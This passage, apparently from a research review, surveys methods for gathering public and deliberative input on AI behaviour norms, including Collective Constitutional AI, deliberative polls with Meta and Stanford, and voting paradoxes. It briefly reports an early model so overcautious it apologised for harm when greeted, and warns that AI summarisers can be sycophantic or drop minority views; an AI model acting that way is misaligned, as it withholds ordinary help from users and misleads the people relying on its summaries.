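OpenAI's participants judged cases and left the company to write the rules. An earlier project, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, published in October 2023, asked people for the rules themselves. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public input into technology. The scholarly account of the project, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), explains that Huang and Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project ran the collection of public input, while Anthropic's staff trained the models.

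About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own but cannot reply to each other. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Many people in pilot tests were confused and wrote off-topic statements, so the organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI. This probably made the participants better informed but less like the general public.

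Moderators removed statements that they considered hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically infeasible, which left 275. Participants voted on 34 statements on average, so most of them never judged most of the statements. Polis identified two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic kept only statements with enough support in both.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Requiring support in both groups prevented one group from outvoting the other, but it also left some of the hardest conflicts out of the principles. For example, a statement that put the common good before individual rights failed, as did one that put individual liberty before collective welfare. A model trained on the remaining principles still had to handle requests in which those values clash.

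Anthropic then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. Three statements about racism and sexism became one long principle that begins "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism". Anthropic removed duplicates partly so that repeated ideas would not count extra, but acknowledges that keeping them might have represented majority opinion better. The final constitution therefore depended on its editors as well as on the public. If a second team turned the same statements into principles, comparing the two results would show how much the editing mattered.

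About half of the concepts and values in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution, and people found the two equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public version showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes.

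None of these tests measured how well the model followed the public's rules. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models, which it calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. Settings that the public never discussed also mattered. Early versions of both models prioritized harmlessness so heavily that one answered "hey" with an apology for its previous harmful responses, and Anthropic had to rebalance the training. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it.

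Bell and colleagues argue that developers need both rules that people state in advance and rules inferred from real answers. People who rate answers seldom mention dangers that current models already avoid, so their reasons include few principles about rare but serious harms. People who describe their values in advance do raise such dangers, but few would think of a rule against using the phrase "in English" dismissively.

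To combine the two, Bell and colleagues used language models to turn raters' reasons from HelpSteer2 and statements of values from PRISM into candidate principles. They then grouped similar principles and selected the most representative or predictive ones. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from comparisons alone, and considered it more coherent, more pluralistic and better grounded in morality. Training a model on it made little difference to benchmark scores, although the model's answers emphasised ethics, safety and non-discrimination more. People's approval of a constitution is therefore weak evidence about how a model trained on it will perform.

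### Separating goals from predictions

The two people who disagreed about the medicine rule wanted the same outcome but made different predictions. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya et al., 2024) calls this mixture of values and predictions "normative-empirical conflation". It proposes asking the public which outcomes and values matter, then having experts write the rules they expect to serve those outcomes and values. A member of the public can then say that a user in a health crisis should survive, even if they don't know which reply makes survival most likely.

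They tried this with requests about mental health, which they divided into three levels of risk:

1. About 300 Americans took part in an online dialogue. GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements that had support across different groups.
2. Seven mental-health experts refined the objectives in two hours of workshops.
3. Another 300 or so Americans voted. An objective survived if more than 75% of people supported it, including more than 66% of the least supportive group.
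4. Experts helped to write between 9 and 27 rules for each level of risk, and judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective.
5. GPT-4o scored chatbots' answers against the rules, with more weight on the rules that experts expected to help most.

The final sets of objectives had 96–98% support overall and at least 92% in every group the researchers examined, including each political party. An earlier process that asked the public about a policy for mental-health questions reached only 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating goals from predictions explains the higher support. Objectives may also be easier to agree on because they leave hard choices open, and the vote had already removed the less popular ones.

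The experts were less certain that the rules would achieve the objectives. For each rule and objective, Konya and colleagues subtracted the share of experts who expected the rule to hurt from the share who expected it to help. The average was 0.35, which is the result if, for example, 45% of experts expect a rule to help, 10% expect it to hurt and the rest expect no effect.

Across 65 answers, the scores correlated at 0.84 with mental-health experts' direct judgements of how well each answer served the objectives. This supports using the rules to apply expert judgement to many more answers. But experts had also shaped the rules. Nobody measured what happened to users, so the experts' predictions remain untested.

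The method also leaves some value judgements outside the public's control. A rule may help one objective, such as respecting a user's wishes, and hurt another, such as keeping her safe. The formula gives every objective equal weight when it averages a rule's effects, even though the researchers had ranked the objectives by the public's preferences.

### Tools for reflecting before answering

People may also need help working out what they want. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that questions people about their values. In one study, 21 participants watched simulated agents gather apples and explained whether one agent was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed which features each person was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered. Seven participants then revised their judgements.

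An AI judge that received a person's dialogue predicted her later verdicts with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective questions. In a second study, where nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk, the accuracies were 65% and 53%. The dialogue may have helped people form clearer views, or it may only have given the judge more information about views they already held. Some participants also changed their definition of respect after the system suggested new features, so the system could have influenced the verdicts it was meant to predict.

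In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool on requests closer to ordinary chatbot use. Five computer science graduate students each chose a request from CoVal, ranked its four answers, and wrote a short specification of how an assistant should respond. They then spent about 35 minutes exploring a tree of the decisions behind many possible answers, such as how to interpret the request and what to assume about the user.

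Two of the five people changed their ideal answer. One had wanted the assistant to answer a question about skin-whitening products in Asia by saying that they promote a harmful beauty standard, but now wanted it to give the history and market context and ask what the user would like to explore. Two others still wanted the assistant to refuse a request but added a reason or an offer of help, and the fifth kept the same answer but added three considerations. Confidence rose for three people and fell for two. One of those two explained that "more clarity makes me less confident", so a developer should not treat rising confidence as proof of better reflection.

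Like Arzberger and colleagues' reflection task, the study had no comparison group. Some people might also have changed their minds after another 35 minutes with the four original answers. A stronger test would randomly assign people to use a reflection tool or spend the same time on the original task. Two weeks later, the researchers could check which group's rules had changed less and which group's rules better matched its verdicts on new cases.

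Some consequences become clear only after a rule is in use. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking people for a judgement immediately and again once the effects are visible. A supporter of the medicine rule might reconsider after a chatbot has told her to see a doctor about a vitamin tablet. But she would not learn from her own experience how the rule affects the nurse or the teenager. For that, she would need other evidence or a discussion with people in their position. She could get these from a mini-public, a group chosen by lot to study and discuss an issue.

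### Public consultations since 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to seek outside views, but neither appears to have published another large exercise in which the public's judgements led directly to proposed rules. In early 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The study with the ranker followed that August. In its March 2026 account of how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI lists public feedback among the reasons for changes and says it is investing in collective alignment, but reports no new round. The 982 people in CoVal's follow-up tested the criteria but did not revise the Spec.

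In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in it that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and they thank external reviewers for their feedback. Outsiders can read and criticise the constitution but have no vote on it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic decides which values count, and that such a thorough document seems to settle questions that should stay open to public debate.

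Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these talks will inform the constitution and how it trains Claude. These participants can supply arguments that a random sample might never raise, but their agreement would not show what the public thinks.

Anthropic (2026) ran a much larger survey in November and December 2025, asking nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Nearly half ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64% feared job losses. A sample that large can measure opinion precisely, even within single states. But these answers don't establish norms for AI behaviour. People who fear job losses may disagree about whether Claude should help a manager who wants to automate a department, warn her about the effects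 on her staff, or refuse.

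## Informing a group that deliberates over norms

An ordinary survey records people's current opinions, however little they know about the subject. Someone who has never thought about the medicine rule can still tick "support". To learn what people would think after studying the rule and hearing from those it affects, an organiser has to give them time, facts and other people to talk to.

### Considered judgements

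In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls set out conditions for what he called a considered judgement. The person making it must have looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. She must not stand to gain or lose by her answer, and she must feel sure of it. The case must also involve an actual conflict.

This is less demanding than the full-information accounts of well-being. To judge the medicine rule, she would have to find out what users do when a chatbot sends them to a doctor, and listen to the nurse and the teenager, but she would not have to know what it is like to live their lives.

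The condition about personal stakes is harder to meet. A pharmacist may gain customers from the medicine rule, and a person without health insurance may lose her only free adviser. Almost everyone uses chatbots or deals with people who do, so organisers can't assemble a group with no stake. They can at least choose participants at random, so that the mix of stakes in the group resembles the mix in the wider population.

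The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 as a way to estimate what the public would think if it had good information and time to discuss it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the result is hypothetical. If a panel comes to support the medicine rule after a weekend of study, millions of users still won't have studied it, and they may resent the rule.

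### The steps of a deliberative poll

| Step | What the organisers do | How their choices can bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Invite a random sample of the population | People interested in the subject accept more often |
| First survey | Record opinions and knowledge | The listed options limit what people can say |
| Briefing | Provide facts, and arguments for and against each proposal | Omissions and examples can favour one side |
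| Small groups | Have people discuss the proposals with a moderator | A confident speaker or the moderator can steer the group |
| Questions to experts | Put the groups' questions to a panel | The organisers choose who answers |
| Second survey | Repeat the first survey | People may give the answers they think the organisers want |
| Control group | Survey similar people who did not take part | Existing differences can look like effects of the event |

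Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several of these polls on AI with Meta, under the name "community forums". *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one held in October 2023 about how chatbots should behave. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these to a weekend of online discussion and kept the other 1,502 as controls. Only 1,545 people took part, fewer than one in ten of those interviewed. YouGov had drawn its interviewees from people who had signed up to answer surveys, so even the initial sample was not drawn at random from the whole population.

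YouGov then weighted the results to match each country on traits such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for a panel that is unusually interested in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while a Pew Research Center survey that July had found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Pew's question was narrower, but the gap is large. This gap matters because American chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to say that people should be free to use chatbots as they like, including for romantic relationships. If users make up 60% of a panel but 20% of the public, and the two groups differ by 25 points, the panel will overstate the public's support by 10 points.

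Participants met by video in small groups. Stanford's software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil and led the group through the agenda. The agenda had 38 proposals, so even ten hours of discussion would have left only about 16 minutes for each.

The control group shows what would have happened without the event only if its members resemble the participants. Of the people invited to the discussions, 38.9% took part, whereas 73.8% of the controls completed their second survey, so the participants were more strongly selected for keenness than the controls. A fairer comparison would include everyone invited, whether or not they attended. This isn't possible for Brazil, at least, because the organisers sent the second survey only to attendees and controls.

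In Germany, participants and controls already disagreed before the event. Their average ratings differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, when chance alone would produce about two. On a scale from 0 to 10, controls gave an average of 4.83 to letting informed users form romantic relationships with chatbots, and participants gave 3.77. Researchers can subtract the controls' change from the participants' change, but this estimates the event's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

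### Who writes the briefing

Organisers probably have the most influence through the briefing, because participants have little else in common to argue from. A briefing can favour one side even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a briefing on the medicine rule might open with a man who poisoned himself by following a chatbot's advice on doses, or with a woman who lives three hours from the nearest clinic. Both cases may be real, but a panel that reads about the man will probably like the rule more than one that reads about the woman.

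Stanford asks an advisory committee to check its briefings for balance. For the 2023 forum, the committee also provided many of the experts who answered participants' questions. A consideration that the committee overlooked in the briefing may therefore be missing from the experts' answers too.

The list of proposals can also shape the result, even before participants read any facts. In November 2025, Meta held a forum about products such as its AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Participants considered proposals on when the glasses should record and who should decide how people use them. They could support letting governments decide, but none of these proposals was to ban the glasses from public places. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that deliberative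 polls are only interactive surveys, because participants cannot write proposals together.

In a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they put in more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The sponsor was a government rather than a company, but it still had an interest in the answer because the question was about its own conduct. A sample of 40 people also represents the public much less reliably than a sample of several hundred.

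Between 2023 and 2025, the Stanford forums polled ten national samples on whether AI has a positive impact on their lives. The share who thought so rose after deliberation in all ten, from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 points in Turkey. In the United States it rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023, and in a new sample from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. This pattern makes the briefing worth examining.

Learning may explain the rise. *Science and Technology*, a research page from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, summarises a separate controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues. People who learned about concrete uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it. But the briefings may also have featured attractive uses, or people may have enjoyed the event. Many participants in 2023 also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys.

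A control group can't separate these explanations, because it only shows that the event changed people's minds, which a one-sided briefing would also do. To measure the briefing's influence, organisers could ask two teams with opposing views to write a briefing each, then randomly assign each small group to read one of them. If 70% support the medicine rule after reading one and 50% after reading the other, the choice of briefing changes support by 20 percentage points. A sponsor could then publish both figures, or have the two teams write a single text that both accept.

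### Measuring what people learned

Organisers usually measure informedness by asking the same factual questions before and after the event. Suppose a panel's share of correct answers rises from 45% to 62%. Some people may have looked up an answer after the first survey or read about it in the news, which the control group can reveal. If the controls' share rises from 45% to 49%, the event accounts for about 13 points:

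(62 − 45) − (49 − 45) = 13

Lucky guesses hide part of the gain. If every question has four options, and everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, then

share correct = share who know + (1 − share who know) / 4

By this formula, the share who knew the answer rose from about 27% to 49% in the panel and from 27% to 32% among controls, so the event added about 17 percentage points.

At the 2025 forum on AI glasses, 319 Americans answered five questions:

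| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI (the most advanced kind) is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What a hallucination is | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

The average rise is 13.4 points, but the report gives no scores for the controls, so some of the rise may have come from taking the test twice. People learned definitions much better than they learned how AI works. The result on the last question is odd, because guessing among four options would give 25%. The question may have required several correct answers, or many people may have shared a misconception that the briefing did not correct.

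Organisers can also check whether opinions changed most among the people who learned most. If support for the medicine rule fell by 15 points among those who learned a lot and by three points among everyone else, information is a plausible cause. But the people who learned a lot may also have been more engaged, and changed their minds because they listened more closely to the others. People who knew the facts at the start can't show any gain, and with only five questions, someone who guessed badly the first time and well the second will appear to have learned a lot. A better test would be to give an extra fact sheet to half of the small groups, chosen at random.

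Some changes of belief can't be classed as learning or error. After the 2023 forum, more people in all four countries agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, which is well established. More people also agreed that chatbots will make people feel less lonely (from 31.3% to 38.9% in Germany), and fewer thought that chatbots will make students lose the ability to think critically. These last two beliefs are predictions that nobody could have marked right or wrong in 2023, so a factual test would not show whether a briefing that changed them had made people's expectations more accurate.

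Factual scores are also a poor measure of whether people understand a trade-off. A participant may know that a hallucination is a confident falsehood and therefore support a rule that a chatbot must stay silent unless it is at least 95% sure. Suppose the chatbot is 80% sure of each of 200 answers, and its confidence is accurate. The rule would then prevent about 40 false answers but also withhold about 160 true ones. She might still support the rule, but her judgement isn't informed until she knows how many true answers it would withhold.

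To test for this, organisers could ask who would be worse off under a rule, or what would happen to correct answers if the chatbot had to be more certain. They could also ask each person to give the best argument against her own view, and have people who hold the opposite view judge whether she has stated it fairly.

### Scoring the discussion

Researchers can also study the discussion itself. In 2003 Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and two colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index, which they designed for parliamentary debates. Coders read a transcript, pick out each speech that makes a demand about what should or should not happen, and score it on several scales.

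| What coders score | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Someone interrupts the speaker | The speaker can finish |
| Level of justification | No reason | Several reasons, each linked to the demand |
| Content of justification | The interests of the speaker's own group | The common good, or the needs of the worst off |
| Respect for groups | Disparages the people whom a policy would help | Speaks well of them |
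| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores or belittles them | Acknowledges their value |
| Constructive politics | Sticks to a position | Proposes a compromise |

Suppose one participant supports the medicine rule because doctors can check for drug interactions and because the rule treats all users alike. Another says that her father asked a chatbot about his heart pills, was told to see a doctor, and stopped taking the pills because the clinic was three hours away. Coders would give the first statement a high score for justification. They may not score the second at all because it makes no demand, even though it may be the most useful thing the group hears.

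In the 1990s the political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders had already objected that standards of this kind favour people who are used to speaking in calm, general arguments, and undervalue stories and personal testimony. Later versions of the index record storytelling as well. None of them checks facts, so a well-organised argument from a false premise can earn a high score. (The Deliberative Reason Index, a newer measure, looks at whether participants' opinions fit together instead of how they speak.)

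This objection affects how to read a recent experiment on preparing people for discussion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, divided 1,173 Americans into 391 groups. Before the discussion, some people reflected with a chatbot that asked about their views without steering them, some reflected alone, and some did neither. Chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the index than groups that had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. The 0.31 difference is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would score higher than a randomly chosen group without reflection about 59% of the time.

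The chatbot helped most in groups that disagreed, where better discussion is most needed. Its users also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them and a better understanding of their reasons. But the improvement may have come partly from more sophisticated justifications, because people who have just explained their views to a chatbot have practised the style of speech that scores well on the index. Testing whether users could correctly state their opponents' reasons would give more convincing evidence of understanding than their own reports.

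### What the forums found

The table shows how Americans' views on five proposals changed at the 2025 forum on AI glasses.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 14.9% | 4.4% |
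| The user controls processing and recording | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people there use the glasses | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 0.4% |

Most people who had no opinion beforehand gave one afterwards. They may have formed a considered judgement, or they may have felt they should have an opinion by then. Their answers can also make a proposal's gain in popularity look larger than it is. Support for glasses that ask first rose by 4.7 points, but opposition also rose, by 3.5 points, and the average rating stayed at about 5.6 out of 10.

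Opposition to glasses that record by themselves rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Participants worried about leaks and about bystanders who had not agreed to be recorded. They also noted an exception: a blind user might want the glasses to read signs aloud without asking permission each time. These remarks are better evidence than the definition scores that some participants understood the trade-off, although a few remarks don't show how many did.

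When the same people imagined a world ten years in the future where many people wear such glasses, their answers changed little, and 82.6% still wanted the user in control. Rawls's condition that the case be real is a reason to give these answers less weight, because participants were predicting how they would feel in a society nobody has seen. More than half of them also spent no time using AI for work or school.

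Earlier forums covered other products. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes a forum on AI agents with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Participants broadly supported personalised AI, within limits.

In 2025 Stanford announced a forum on AI agents for several companies to share. The first to join were Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, and the Collective Intelligence Project advised, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. That November, 503 people from the United States and India took part. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing, and some also answered participants' questions.

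Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarise the results without percentages. Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses them from location or language.

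The support for risky uses depends on a prediction that the safeguard will work. If users get 50 requests for approval a day, many will probably click "yes" without reading. To make an informed judgement, a panel therefore needs experimental evidence of how often people catch an agent's mistakes when asked for approval, which it can't get by deliberating.

Sharing one forum among several companies may reduce any single sponsor's influence over the agenda, but all six companies have an interest in people using AI. Neither summary mentions a product or policy that changed as a result. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence and had no authority. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions.

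### AI as a source of facts and as a moderator

Fishkin has described a conflict between three democratic goals: giving everyone an equal say, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully. A deliberative poll sacrifices mass participation for the other two. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) hope AI could ease this conflict. Deliberation is also expensive. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) count careful sampling, trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants among the costs of a deliberative poll. They argue that AI could moderate discussions and summarise contributions for little extra money per participant. They want it to make information easier to access but not to do participants' thinking for them.

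Stanford's forums already work partly this way. Software moderates the discussions, and before the 2025 forum on AI glasses, participants could question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials. Among American participants, 56.5% used it. This restriction should make the chatbot less likely to invent facts, but it also means the chatbot can't answer questions about anything the briefing leaves out, such as a drawback.

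A chatbot with web access could fill such gaps, but it could also mislead participants. Jain and colleagues' raters tended to trust an AI fact-checker even when it was wrong, while quotes and search results helped them without causing this misplaced trust. In a forum, one shared chatbot could give every small group the same wrong answer, and discussion would not correct it because everybody would have heard it. The chatbot should therefore show its sources, and organisers should include questions with known answers to measure how often it misleads people.

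Enríquez and colleagues also warn of sycophancy, which participants' satisfaction would not reveal. They add that AI summaries often leave out minority opinions. If a summary of the groups' questions omits the one about users without a doctor, the experts will not answer it.

Automated moderation can affect opinions as well. After the 2025 forum, more than 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Those 20% may have been reacting to its prompts to consider arguments on both sides. Organisers could test for an effect on opinions by randomly assigning some groups to human moderators and comparing the groups' final opinions.

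### Lower trust in AI-run deliberation

People who attend such a forum have already agreed to an AI moderator. To find out how others feel, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. An AI did the work in three of the descriptions, chosen at random, and people did it in the other three.

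When an AI did the task, people were slightly less willing to take part (by 0.30 points, about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected a slightly worse discussion (by 0.29 points, about 0.22 standard deviations). They particularly disliked having an AI summarise or organise arguments, the tasks where many researchers expect it to help most. They rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking.

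People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no reluctance, so the average understates the reluctance of everyone else. If an AI-run forum on chatbot norms puts off the people who worry most about AI, its panel will lean towards AI from the start. Organisers can check for this by comparing how people who accept and people who decline view AI, and by offering a version with human moderators.

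Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured people's interest in an event described to them, not whether they attended one, and their respondents had not tried the tools. Using the tools may reassure people. In an earlier experiment that Tessler and colleagues discuss, participants endorsed group statements written by an AI more than those written by human mediators.

A more radical proposal is to let AI agents do the deliberating. In a test with 746 participants, Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had agents discuss AI policy on people's behalf. Most participants would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. For example, if people rated the single model 5 and direct participation 8, they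 would rate the agents about 7. For perceived fairness, the figure was 82%.

The agents moved policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but agents told to talk more or cooperate less had more influence. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain an advantage over equally well-informed people who don't. Prabhu suggests using agents for technical subjects that would require training, or for decisions that depend on information a company can't share. In those cases the agent may read the evidence, but the person it represents has not, so her own judgement is no better informed.

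## Testing whether a group's norms are consistent and would be reached again

A panel that has studied the facts still has to combine its members' views into one set of norms. Those norms can contradict each other even if each member's views are consistent, and another panel with the same briefing might have chosen different norms.

### How consistent people produce inconsistent rules

A user asks a chatbot how to fast for five days, and three panel members must decide whether the chatbot can answer without a warning. They agree that a request that could affect other people needs a warning. They still have to decide whether this request concerns only the user, and whether requests that concern only the user can be answered without one.

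| | This request concerns only the user | Such requests need no warning | This request needs no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. Member 3, for example, wants a warning because a parent who faints may be looking after small children. But a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If a developer copied all three majority verdicts into its behaviour specification, the model would have instructions both to give the warning and to leave it out.

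Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, who may find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma and prove that switching to another voting rule does not remove it. If a procedure accepts any combination of consistent individual views, counts all members equally and treats all propositions alike, it will sometimes leave a question undecided, contradict itself or reject something that follows from its other verdicts.

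A procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can decide only by how many members support each proposition. Of the three members above, two think that the request concerns only the user, two think that such requests need no warning, and two think that this request does need one. If two supporters are enough, the panel accepts all three propositions and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the panel can't accept that the request needs a warning, so it has to accept that it needs none. It then also has to accept that the request concerns only the user, but that proposition has only two supporters, which is not enough.

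A panel therefore has to give something up.

| Way out | Cost |
|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | The panel may adopt a conclusion that most members reject |
| Vote only on the conclusion | The panel has no agreed reasons to apply to the next case |
| Let a chair or editor resolve contradictions | Some people's judgement counts for more |
| Require a very large majority | Many questions stay undecided |
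| Discuss until views line up | They may never line up, or may do so through conformity |

Voting on premises can even produce a decision that every voter opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. The majority view on each premise therefore supports the sacrifice, but all three employees oppose it because each rejects one of the premises. In Konya and colleagues' process, the public voted on objectives and experts then wrote the rules, so there is a similar risk that the public would reject the rules.

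The panel needs a larger majority when more propositions are linked. With k linked propositions, accepting only those with support above (k − 1)/k guarantees that the accepted ones do not contradict each other. The fasting example has three, so each would need more than two-thirds. Every majority in the table is exactly two-thirds, so the panel would adopt nothing. With ten linked propositions, each would need more than 90%.

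Discussion makes a group's majority views consistent if the members can afterwards be lined up, as on a political spectrum, so that for each proposition all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose own views are consistent. Members can still disagree, as long as they do so along a single dimension.

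Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A developer that consults a new panel every few months could collect contradictory norms in the same way. The developer can reduce this risk by asking each panel to vote again on any older norms that a new one affects.

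### The Deliberative Reason Index

A panel's norms may be consistent with one another but have little connection to its members' reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether people who share reasons also favour the same options. Participants privately rate their agreement with 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and then rank a small set of options. For the medicine rule, a consideration might be "Many people cannot afford a doctor", and an option might be "Recommend a doctor only when the risk is serious".

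For every pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation for the considerations and another for the options. Each ranges from −1 (opposite answers) to 1 (identical answers). In the form that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives,

index = 1 − 2 × average gap between a pair's two correlations

The table shows three people before and after a discussion.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options, before | Agreement on options, after |
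|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ana and Carl | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Ben and Carl | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The gaps beforehand are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. Their average is 0.3, so the index is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Ben and Carl are the odd pair, because they favour similar options for different reasons. Afterwards, their rankings differ about as much as their reasons do, the average gap is 0.1 and the index is 0.8. The index has doubled although the group agrees less about what to do. (Flechtner gives −1 as the lowest possible score, but by this formula two people with identical reasons and opposite rankings would score −3.)

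Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, calculated the index for 19 forums, most of them mini-publics, and found that it rose in 16. In their statistical model, taking part in a forum raised it by 0.113. The index rose most dramatically in a citizens' jury on a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, Australia, from −0.07 (about what random answers would produce) to 0.49. The jurors had shared many concerns from the start, but misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers had divided them over whether to pave the road, close it or leave it alone.

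In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, the index improved in two deliberating groups but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that people did not simply conform, because the surveys were private, so nobody gained by pretending to agree, and because moving towards the same options without sharing the reasons would lower the index. Pairs who still disagreed about both reasons and options also became more consistent. These are good arguments against simple conformity, but a group that adopted one persuasive member's reasons and conclusion could still score well.

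The forums that did best spent time at the start building the group, for example by letting participants write their own rules for the discussion. When the issue was complex and the group had not been prepared in this way, participants seemed to reason worse if they had the prospect of directly influencing policy. Niemeyer and colleagues had suspected that people close to a decision would argue strategically. A developer that promises to be bound by a panel's norms may therefore get less carefully considered norms unless it prepares the group well.

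The analysis covers only 387 of the 722 participants, and all the forums were in Western countries. The result also depends on which considerations the researchers put in the survey. They usually draw these from long interviews and media coverage, and Flechtner (2025) warns in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* that the lack of a standard method makes results hard to compare. If a survey on the medicine rule left out the cost of seeing a doctor, two people who disagreed because only one of them could afford it would appear to disagree despite having all the same reasons.

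In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner adds that the index doesn't capture who holds power among the participants, or contributions that aren't statements, such as stories. Like the Discourse Quality Index, it doesn't check facts.

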